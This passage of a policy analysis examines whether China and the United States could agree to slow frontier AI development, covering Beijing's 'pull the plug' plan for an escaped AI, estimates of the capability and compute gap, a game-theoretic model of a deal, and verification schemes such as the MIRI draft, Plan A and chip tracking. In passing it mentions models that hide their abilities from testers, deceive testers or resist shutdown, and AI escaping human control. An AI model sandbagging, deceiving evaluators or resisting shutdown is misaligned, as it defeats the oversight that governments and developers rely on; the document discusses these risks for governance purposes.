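Chinese leaders may believe that an AI system could escape human control, but not permanently. In *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026), Lily Kuo of the New York Times writes that Beijing's response to a rogue AI could be simply to "pull the plug, impose an internet blackout" and arrest those responsible.

The confidence has some basis. After riots in Xinjiang in July 2009, the authorities cut most of the region off from the internet for about ten months. Few other governments could do that to more than twenty million people. Officials with that power may reasonably see an escaped AI as a police emergency, to be handled by monitoring and quick reaction, and they would have much less reason to accept limits on development. This would explain why Chinese texts can describe the danger in such alarming terms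 while showing little concern about the pace of development, and why Xi and Chen both ask for early warnings and emergency response.

The plan works only if the authorities notice in time and can reach every copy. TC260's own document gives reasons to doubt both conditions. A model that hides its abilities from testers may not trigger a warning. The committee also points out that developers cannot repair every copy of an open-weight model after release, because users run the copies themselves. The leading Chinese developers release many of their models this way, and a blackout in China would not affect a copy running in Brazil.

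Shutting AI down would also become harder each year. By Chen's figures, more than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June 2026, and Chinese systems processed over 140 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day. Through its "AI Plus" program, Beijing is trying to bring AI into hospitals, factories and government offices. If these come to depend on AI, officials will hesitate longer before switching it off, so Beijing's growth policy is gradually weakening its emergency plan. Chinese official texts have not addressed this conflict.

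### What would count as proof

A government that didn't fear AI could publish most of these texts too. A policy that sacrificed growth or an advantage over the United States would be stronger evidence that China's government does.

Binding tests for dangerous behavior would be one such policy. If the CAC refused to register a profitable Chinese model for deceiving testers or resisting shutdown, outsiders would learn more about the government's beliefs than they would from another edition of the framework. Requiring tests before or during training would be stronger evidence still, because a rule that applies only at release lets a laboratory build and use the model in private.

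A limit on capability would be the clearest sign that the Chinese government believes AI could escape human control. Regulators could forbid developers to let AI systems run their own training without human approval, for example, or require a license above a certain amount of compute. China has announced neither. A large public budget for research on controlling advanced AI would also be evidence if it included scarce chips, because the government would be taking them away from companies that want to train models. More money for research on protecting data or filtering content would be only weak evidence.

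The United States has no binding limits to prevent loss of control either, so judging by such limits would suggest that neither government believes in the danger. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and it expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Washington briefly blocked two Anthropic models that month, but it did so over cybersecurity.

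A more charitable explanation for China's lack of limits is that the government may think superintelligence would be uncontrollable, but believe that Chinese companies are well behind and that the Americans will meet the danger first. It would then see no need to restrain its own companies until their models caught up. The promised AI law should give the first real indication of whether China will limit development. If the drafters keep the exemption for models that companies develop but do not offer to the public, China will still be regulating the use of AI but not its development.

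## How fast Chinese developers are moving, and whether being behind favours a deal

China's interest in a slowdown also depends on how far its developers lag behind American ones, and on whether they are trying to build the kind of AI that a slowdown would limit. Until recently, many Western specialists thought they were not trying to build it.

### What Chinese companies are trying to build

The fullest version of this view is a 2025 essay in The Wire China by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance. They wrote that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They said that most of its influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent and that its top leaders had not made it a national target, and they saw no sign of a state program like the Manhattan Project. They argued that the race was between American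 companies that used China as a justification. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, gave a similar account in *Chinese AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, saying that Chinese developers cared less about recursive self-improvement than about practical applications.

Chinese policy fits this description fairly well. The State Council's August 2025 plan for "AI Plus", the country's main AI policy, aims for adoption of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but sets no target for how capable the models should be. AI Plus is also central to the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, which Chatham House's *Same engine, new fuel* describes as Xi's bet on combining AI with China's factories. Matt Sheehan told Thompson that AI is now "far and away the technology they care the most about", but that they see it as an aid to a huge number of industries. A government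 that mainly wants adoption would give up less in a slowdown than one that wants AGI, because hospitals and factories could spend years learning to use the models that already exist.

A transcript of a May 2026 meeting between investors and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, leaked in July. DeepSeek did not confirm that it was authentic, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026). But *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* ("What did Liang Wenfeng discuss in his closed meeting of 3 hours and 44 minutes?") (李 and 温, 2026) reports that a firm that had invested in DeepSeek vouched for it. Huxiu, a business site that published the full text, warned that software had transcribed the recording and that some names and numbers could be wrong.

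Liang said DeepSeek works only on AGI and treats its products as by-products. He described progress as a series of steps. Models that reason step by step came first, agents are the current step, and next should come a model that keeps learning after its training ends. He said such a model could do nearly everything people do, including developing its own successor, and called that point a singularity. He expected it to be gradual, according to Elsewhere, an outlet that collected remarks from the meeting. He also said DeepSeek builds its models primarily for its own researchers because that is the fastest way to AGI. This is effectively recursive self-improvement. Liang said only a shortage of compute was stopping DeepSeek from building larger models, and he did not mention caution as a reason to hold back.

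The Chinese government is now helping to pay for a company whose declared aim is AGI, though this is a long way from a Manhattan Project. DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) in June from investors including a national AI fund, according to *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻* (林, 2026), a Hangzhou newspaper's report on the leaked investor meeting.

Other Chinese developers have similar ambitions. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, gives its goals as AGI and globalization, and that other laboratories talk on earnings calls about unleashing self-improving AI. Chorzempa called himself an outlier for thinking that Chinese firms take these goals so seriously. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) covers AGI-Next, a summit that Tsinghua University and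 the developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, held in Beijing in January 2026. At the summit, Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI for Tencent, said that AI was already starting to learn by itself, gradually rather than suddenly. He gave the example of Claude, which was writing most of the code for its own programming tool.

Founders have commercial reasons to talk like this. Liang was speaking to investors, and Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, described a plan for self-improving AI shortly before the company sold shares to the public. Asia Society's visitors in July found that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and see it as one long-term goal among several. A system that met this definition could do AI research, and so could begin recursive self-improvement, even though the definition sounds modest next to superintelligence.

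### A slower route through robots

Zhang's plan involves robots, which is typical of Chinese researchers. According to Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, American laboratories mostly expect AI to improve itself by writing better software, perhaps within months, while Chinese ones tend to expect a longer process in the physical world. In that process, a model first learns to handle images and sound as well as text. It then learns to predict how its surroundings will respond to an action. Finally, a robot acts, and the results become new training data. The speed of this process is limited by how fast robots can move around and collect data. Developers in Wuhan also hope that AGI will emerge from exposing AI to the whole range of human activity, according to CSET's *Wuhan’s AI Development*.

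Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab thinks the preference comes partly from China having few advanced chips but a strong robotics industry. The idea has also reached the government. The new Five-Year Plan promises to explore paths to AGI and lists robotics among the fields to encourage, but its executive summary doesn't mention AGI. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not yet convinced. Officials who expect AGI to take this slower route may see no urgency in negotiating a slowdown.

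Qian also warns that Chinese laboratories do much of what Americans call recursive self-improvement without using the term. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute said its AI system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. The institute also fed records of AI agents' work back into training. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers see as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code, about the share that Anthropic reported in June. The share of code AI writes is a poor guide to how much AI speeds up research. Still, a treaty would have to define recursive self-improvement by what laboratories do, because some Chinese developers might not recognize their own work in the term.

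### How large the gap is

Estimates of the gap range from about 3% to a year and a half, and the choice of method explains much of the difference.

Some researchers measure the gap in months. Epoch AI, an American research group, combines many tests into one index and compares when American and Chinese models reached the same level. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of four to fourteen months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses item response theory, a statistical method from school testing that estimates the difficulty of every task and the ability of every model together, so that models can be compared even if they took different tests. In May 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which Zhipu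 had released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December, a gap of six months.

The gap looks smaller when expressed as a percentage. Stanford's annual AI Index put it at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence calculated a gap of 6% for June, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year (ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026)). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3%, the lowest yet.

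Such percentages compare test scores, which bunch together when a test has become too easy. On a set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 91.4% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 92.9%, but on PortBench, where models must rewrite programs in another programming language, they scored 41.7% and 80.1%. PortBench is private, so developers cannot train their models on its questions. Zhipu claimed that GLM-5.2 was between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but on PortBench CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

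The gap also depends on the skill. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it beat the best public American models at building web pages and other front-end code, prompting Axios' headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found it weaker than the strongest American models at hacking. Given 41 flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never took full control of the target, while the strongest American models did so 20 times on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models.

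Chinese models have since improved at hacking too. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds that this gap has broadly held, since Moonshot's October model performs about as well as one Anthropic released in June.

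The same index can give different estimates of how far China is behind. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely has an exact American match. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that an analyst can compare it with the nearest American model above or below, or fit trend lines to both countries' results. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed ones by four months, or 8 points on its index. But it has also found that the frontier rises by 14 points a year, and at that rate it would take almost seven months to rise 8 points.

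The most recent reports disagree about where the gap is going. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) says the new Kimi model took only 93 days to reach the level of a closed American model, though it was 11 to 12 points behind the best ones on another index. A week earlier, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the gap to nine months. Four to eight months is a reasonable estimate for released models, based on the 2026 tests that measure the gap in time.

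Liang was gloomier. He said DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the United States but hoped to cut the gap to six months and then three, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a selection of quotations from the leak. Published tests may understate the American lead because they mostly leave out models that American companies have not released. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, told the January summit that the gap might be widening, since most American models are closed and Chinese successes are mainly among open ones. The unreleased models may matter more for a slowdown, because companies would use them first to automate their own research.

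The gap in compute is much larger. By the same account, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips and was competing with the Americans using a twentieth of their compute. Liang estimated that training a model as large as the world's largest would take 50,000 Nvidia GB300 chips or 200,000 Huawei 950 chips, excluding chips for research. Huawei's new Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192 chips, so DeepSeek would need about 24 SuperPoDs. Asia Society's contacts described Huawei's chips as roughly two generations behind and said Chinese developers still train their best models largely on foreign chips, which they use through partners abroad. Liang had a reason to stress the shortage because he was raising money, some of it for chips, but these contacts described much the same problem.

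### How followers keep up

If the leading developers quadruple their compute every year, a developer with a twentieth as much would be more than two years behind in compute. Yet Chinese models are only months behind in performance. Chinese engineers have learned to do more with each chip and have also saved effort by copying.

A developer that is behind can see which ideas have already worked for the leader. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later DeepSeek published a comparable model, along with much of the method, so other developers did not have to work it out themselves. Open-weight models spread improvements even faster, because a rival can download one and build on it the same day. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American leaders with dozens of strong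 Chinese developers. A discovery by one of the Chinese developers can quickly help the rest.

Followers also use distillation, because training on a stronger model's answers takes less compute than finding good answers by trial and error. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was so much better at ordinary coding than at hacking. A follower can copy only the answers it can get from the leader's model, and American companies block many requests for help with attacks.

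Chorzempa says Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers in safety as well, and expect to borrow American solutions to the hard problems of alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) and security. If so, safety research done during an American slowdown could help make Chinese models safer, provided the Americans published it. It would also give Chinese laboratories less reason to do such research themselves.

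If the United States slowed down alone, Chinese developers would have less to copy. The earlier example, in which they erased an eight-month lead in sixteen months while the Americans worked at half speed, assumed that they could keep up full speed without a leader to follow. Suppose instead that their speed is *a* + *bg*, where *a* is the speed they achieve by their own research, *g* is the gap in months, and *b* is the speed each month of gap adds by giving them something to copy. If normal American speed is 1 and Chinese developers currently match it from eight months behind, then *a* + 8*b* = 1.

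If Chinese developers' own research provides 60% of their speed, *b* is 0.05. With the Americans at half speed, the Chinese would catch up after about 32 months, twice as long as in the earlier example. If their own research provides only 40%, they would never catch up, and the gap would settle at a little over one month. If the Americans stopped completely, the Chinese would draw level within ten to twelve months in both cases. The United States might therefore be able to slow down moderately by itself and stay ahead, but it could not pause for long.

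The argument that America can safely slow down alone therefore depends on the size of *a*, which nobody has measured. Every model at the top of Epoch's index since 2023 has been American, so there is little evidence of how fast Chinese developers move when nobody is ahead of them. But they have led in narrower areas. ChinaTechNews reports that GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for coding by agents, which suggests that *a* is well above zero.

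### What the side that is behind would gain

A simple calculation shows how much the side that is behind would gain from a deal. Suppose winning the race is worth 1, a tie 0.5, and losing or a catastrophe 0. Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe is 10% in a race and 2% under a deal. These numbers are invented, like those in the earlier games.

A laggard that would win 20% of the races that avoid catastrophe can expect 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18, from racing. A deal that ended in a tie would be worth 0.98 × 0.5, or 0.49, to the laggard, nearly three times as much. The 20% figure is plausible for China. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at the January summit that a Chinese company had at most a 20% chance of taking the lead within three to five years.

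The leader, with an 80% chance of winning, expects 0.72 from racing and the same 0.49 from the deal, so it would refuse the deal. It would prefer the deal only if it thought the risk of catastrophe in a race was above about 39%, because at that risk racing is also worth about 0.49 (0.8 × 0.61).

A deal wouldn't necessarily end in a tie, though. If it froze the gap, the laggard might get only 20% of the benefits, in line with its chance of winning the race, and the leader 80%.

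| | Laggard | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Deal that ends in a tie | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Deal that freezes the gap | 0.196 | 0.784 |

Under the frozen deal, the laggard's gain over racing shrinks from 0.31 to 0.016. Both sides still do slightly better than in a race, but any doubt about whether the other side would comply might outweigh such a small gain. With these numbers, both governments would prefer a deal to racing only if the laggard's share was between about 18% and 27%. If both thought a race had a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe, the range would widen to between 14% and 43%.

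For the country that is behind, the terms of a deal matter at least as much as fear of catastrophe. If China put the risk of catastrophe at 2% whether or not it raced, it would gain nothing from a deal that froze the American lead, since racing and the deal would each be worth 0.196 to it. It would still gain much from a deal that left the two countries tied. An American offer that kept the whole lead and relied on frightening Beijing could therefore fail even if the warnings were true.

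The two governments also have to agree roughly on who is winning. If the United States thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and China thinks its own chance is 40%, then with a 10% risk of catastrophe China would want at least 37% of the benefits, and the United States would offer no more than 27%. No deal would satisfy both unless they thought the risk was above about 18%. The way analysts measure the gap could affect the negotiations, because a Chinese official who believes the gap is 3% will expect more from a race, and demand more from a deal, than one who believes it is eight months.

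The calculation also assumes that coming second is worthless, which is inconsistent with China's policy. AI+ could raise productivity with models that are good but not the best. If second place were worth 0.4, racing would be worth about 0.47 to the laggard, almost as much as the tie.

China's reasons for signing would change as it caught up. Thorbecke reports that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could "also feel the risks" that worry American companies. If he is right, Beijing will worry more as its models improve, but it will also have less to gain from a deal that guarantees a tie. With the two countries level and the risk still at 10%, racing would be worth 0.45 to each, against 0.49 for the tie. Washington would by then prefer the tie too, but it would have lost the lead it could have used to bargain for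 better terms.

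## Could the two countries check each other?

Even if a deal would leave both governments better off than a race, it could fail because neither could tell whether the other was keeping it. The illegal foam makers went unnoticed for about five years, and inspectors would have to catch violations of an AI agreement much faster. How quickly they could do that depends largely on what the agreement limits. Limits on chips would be easier to check than limits on ideas, because inspectors can count chips.

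### Compute, research or capability

Training compute is the easiest thing to check. Training a frontier model requires thousands of specialized chips, so an inspector who knows how many chips a laboratory has and how long it has run them can calculate the largest training run it could have completed.

But compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws on frontier AI mostly rested on the assumption that progress came from scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies were already making gains another way, by letting models reason for longer before answering. Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, is another gap. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the abilities of the model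 it learned from but needed only 3% of the compute. Most rules count the compute used to train the smaller model but not the compute used to train the larger one.

An agreement could limit research instead. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. These measures relate more directly to recursive self-improvement than the size of a training run does. A simple rule on compute might require companies to use 80% of it to serve customers and no more than 20% for research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, suggested that split in an interview summarized by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

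Most of the evidence for such measures is inside the companies, and they guard it closely. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), includes the evaluators' main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative because it could help other developers. METR's staff had seen that evidence, but under a treaty, some of the people asking to see it would work for the Chinese government.

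The other possibility is to limit capability, if governments can agree on how to measure it. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as a measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. For each token in a test text, the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over the whole text, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if choosing between two equally likely tokens.

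According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on this code (a perplexity of about 2.7), and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants companies to adopt common limits and to cross each one only after reaching a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

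A perplexity limit would also account for better algorithms, which a compute limit would not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity a much better measure than compute for that reason, though perhaps not exactly the right one. Mowshowitz also points out that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. In those years OpenAI's models learned to reason at length, mostly through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers. A perplexity limit would have missed nearly all of that progress.

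Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, made much the same objection on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed work on shared measures, but argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. The Rupture Brief reports that in Kaplan's data, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of capabilities. A limit on loss alone would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

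Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one divides the page into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, their losses per token are 0.9 and 1.0. That difference is almost half of OpenAI's improvement from 0.99 to 0.76. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this, but each company also tests on its own private code. China could not check a score calculated on text that only OpenAI could read. The two countries would need a sealed text that no developer had trained on, and some assurance that the model they tested was the developer's strongest. OpenAI's essays on the idea name no outside verifier, while Kaplan's reply suggests evaluators who work inside the companies.

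Perplexity might therefore work as an extra warning sign. The two most detailed designs for a US-China agreement both start with the chips.

### The MIRI draft: stop and hold

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the MIRI draft agreement. It would halt progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would be the first members of the council in charge.

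The draft bans any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. The upper limit is low by recent standards, since DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. The ban would still let people use R1, but not train it again. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms get more out of the same compute each year.

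To enforce the limit, the members would first have police and intelligence agencies find existing chips, using sales records, mandatory declarations, electricity use, whistleblower tips and short-notice inspections. Owners would then have to keep their chips in monitored facilities, and the coalition would track every new chip from the factory. Inspectors would at first have constant physical access to check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do some of this checking.

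Outside the monitored sites, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit for counting other chips, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the 40% utilization assumed earlier, each performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. A group of 16 would need 18 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, where monitoring is supposed to begin, and about five years to reach the upper limit of 10<sup>24</sup>. A small group could therefore break the lower limit unnoticed, but not the upper one. A hundred groups linked over the internet could in principle reach 10<sup>24</sup> in 18 days.

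The ban on research is the hardest part to check. Without it, better algorithms would keep making the permitted models more capable. The draft would therefore outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence, as well as research that would weaken the checks. It relies heavily on interviews and whistleblowers to find violations. Some of this research needs few chips, and a Chinese engineer who reported a secret state project to foreign inspectors would be taking an enormous risk.

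Neither government has the legal powers for such a system, since Trump's June order rules out mandatory licensing and China's rules exempt unreleased models. Legislators can create those powers. After the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a law in 1998 that lets international inspectors into private chemical plants, with a warrant if the owner refuses. But the same law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and that exception would be a large loophole in an AI treaty. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, and this order would at least give Washington the powers before it promised to use them.

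A country could also leave the agreement. Its chips would already be in working data centers, and 2 million H100-equivalents could in principle complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a hundred times the limit, in about a day and a half. The inspectors would see the country leave, but that would give the others little time. The coalition could then treat it like any other state outside the agreement. The research ban would probably delay the country more than the inspections would, because its laboratories would have to start again with old algorithms and whatever researchers had stayed in the field.

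### Plan A: a ceiling that rises

The designers of Plan A expect their deal to break down eventually. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, notes that the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades and that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. He argues that if a pause would only end in another race, the two countries should use the time to develop AI slowly and learn to control it.

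The authors' plan starts with joint control of new chips. Both governments would order the few companies that design and make advanced chips to supply only licensed customers, and would send auditors to the factories. The governments would then count existing chips. Most are in data centers the size of small towns, and the authors expect that many of the others could be traced through customer records. They think the count would find 98.5% of them all.

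The owners would move those chips to licensed data centers, which the plan calls "whitesites". Each country could send auditors to the other's sites and install equipment that shows what the chips are doing. Kokotajlo estimates the hardware would initially cost less than $10 billion, plus 0.1 to 1% of the cost of each new data center. Existing companies would keep training and selling models at these sites, but the models' capability would be capped, and both governments would raise the cap at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AI about as capable as the most brilliant humans and spend years using it for safety research.

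Companies would also have to publish how they train their models, so outsiders could spot dangerous methods. The blog Planned Obsolescence suggests that developers could then stop using them.

The two countries could find it difficult to agree on what is dangerous. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning while it works. American regulators want to ban the method because nobody can test in advance what such a model will learn, but Chinese regulators think it is fine. The president phones Xi, and after they threaten and shout at each other, Xi agrees to a ban that covers both countries. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan specifies in detail how to monitor the chips but has no procedure for deciding what people may do with them, and asks whether the two countries are meant to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis".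 One of Plan A's creators replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better procedure, but that even transparency followed by case-by-case bargaining would be better than the present situation.

The reply is reasonable but incomplete, because a simple rule for disagreements would resolve much of the problem. If both countries must agree before the ceiling rises, a dispute leaves AI where it is, as the more cautious country wants. If companies may do anything until both governments agree to ban it, a dispute lets them continue, which favors the less cautious country. Plan A mixes the two rules, since the countries set a joint ceiling on capability but negotiate bans one method at a time. The MIRI draft, which two countries would also run at first, has less of a problem because its limits stay in place unless the council changes them.

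Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a shared fear of uncontrolled AI does not settle who sets the thresholds or who inspects data centers with military links, and that the answers affect how much power each country ends up with.

Plan A has a drastic answer to withdrawal. Each country would build its new data centers where its rival could easily seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own chips rather than lose them to the other. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction. A commenter quoted in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* could not imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centers on those terms.

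The critical essay's objection is more serious. No instrument can detect that an AI project has become too dangerous in the way that radar can detect incoming nuclear missiles. Governments would have to rely on experts who often disagree, and they might suspect a rival of triggering the destruction for another reason, such as believing that its own economy would suffer less. Researcher Tom Davidson has also warned that the new data centers would be "dry tinder", making a renewed race even faster if the destruction failed.

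Kokotajlo and colleagues themselves put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at only 5 to 20%.

### What inspectors could do today

Both designs depend on equipment that mostly does not exist yet. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, surveyed the possible methods and found that the vast majority needed years of research, but were still fairly hopeful because people with access to the buildings can often substitute for the missing technology.

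Inspectors could start counting chips right away and install cameras to check that none are removed. Satellite images can help them decide where to look, and FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using them alongside other methods. But Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret buildings, because developers can split one training run across many small sites.

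A chip could also prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key, but someone who extracted the key could have another device answer while the real chip was somewhere else. Current chips are probably not secure enough to stop a determined government from doing this.

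Once inspectors have found the chips, they have to determine what the chips are doing. A data center could keep a record of all its computing work, and inspectors could rerun a sample to see whether the results matched. This would require a computing center that both countries trusted not to leak the code. Power consumption alone would probably not reveal training if engineers were trying to disguise it.

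Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, could have fast links inside but only a slow link to the outside. Answering questions sends little data over that link, while training across several groups requires the chips to exchange updates to the whole model. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, one full update is 200 gigabytes. A link that carries 10 megabytes a second would take more than five hours to send it, but could carry more than a million words of text a second. Engineers have found ways to compress updates and send them less often, so the limit would need a wide safety margin. Inspectors could enforce the limit with small changes to existing equipment and without seeing any code.

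A more flexible method attaches a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could record samples of the chip's memory, compare them with the work the owner declared, and control which other chips that chip could connect to. Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be ready in less than two years and fitted to chips already in use. Plan A also allows one to two years for its monitoring technology. That is a long time if the danger is as close as Amodei fears, so a hurried deal would have to start with people, cameras and slow cables.

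Testing each other's models would be harder. Some Nvidia chips can run a program in a sealed part of the hardware, where one country could test the other's model without copying it or revealing the test questions to its owner. But these protections may not hold against a determined state, and nobody yet has tests that reliably show whether a model is safe.

The more inspectors can see, the more secrets they could take home. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement might leak sensitive information. Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a simpler form of this problem. Under New START, the last nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, they could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid the design. Military data centers could probably let inspectors count chips in much the same way. Proving what the chips are computing is harder because a memory sample might contain a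 target list or the design of a weapon. The secure processors might one day confirm that the work was legal without revealing it, but an army would have to trust that its rival had left no back door in them.

The two countries would be tempted to exempt military sites from inspection. If a country had 2 million H100-equivalents and exempted 5% of them, those 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 29 days. That exemption would matter more than all the chips that Plan A expects its census to miss.

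Monitoring could also expose civilians' secrets. According to the critical essay on Plan A, taps on the cables of nearly every data center would let governments read almost anything people asked an AI, including business plans and political strategy. The plan reserves some computing power for services that keep no records, and its author replied that it could reserve much more. A cable limit such as the one described above would reduce this problem, because inspectors would not need to read the traffic.

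### The chips nobody finds

All these methods work only on chips that inspectors have located. Suppose China had 2 million H100-equivalents and hid 30,000 of them, the 1.5% that Plan A's census would miss. The hidden chips would perform 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> useful operations a second. They would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in less than a day and reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 96 days.

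Two million is close to the figure implied by Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at 2.8 million, including chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries.

| Chips that escape the census | Number | Days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
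|---|---|---|
| 1.5% of 2 million | 30,000 | 96 |
| 1.5% of 2.8 million | 42,000 | 69 |
| One in ten smuggled chips | 66,000 | 44 |

A 98.5% success rate looks optimistic because of the smuggled chips. Customer records are a poor guide to where they are, because the recorded buyer often doesn't have them. Even if the census found every other chip among the 2 million, it would have to find more than 95% of the smuggled ones to reach 98.5%. Inspectors also would not know when to stop looking, because Epoch AI's estimate of the number smuggled ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The Chinese government could order the owners to come forward if it wanted the deal to work, but if it wanted to cheat, it would know where to find a ready supply of chips.

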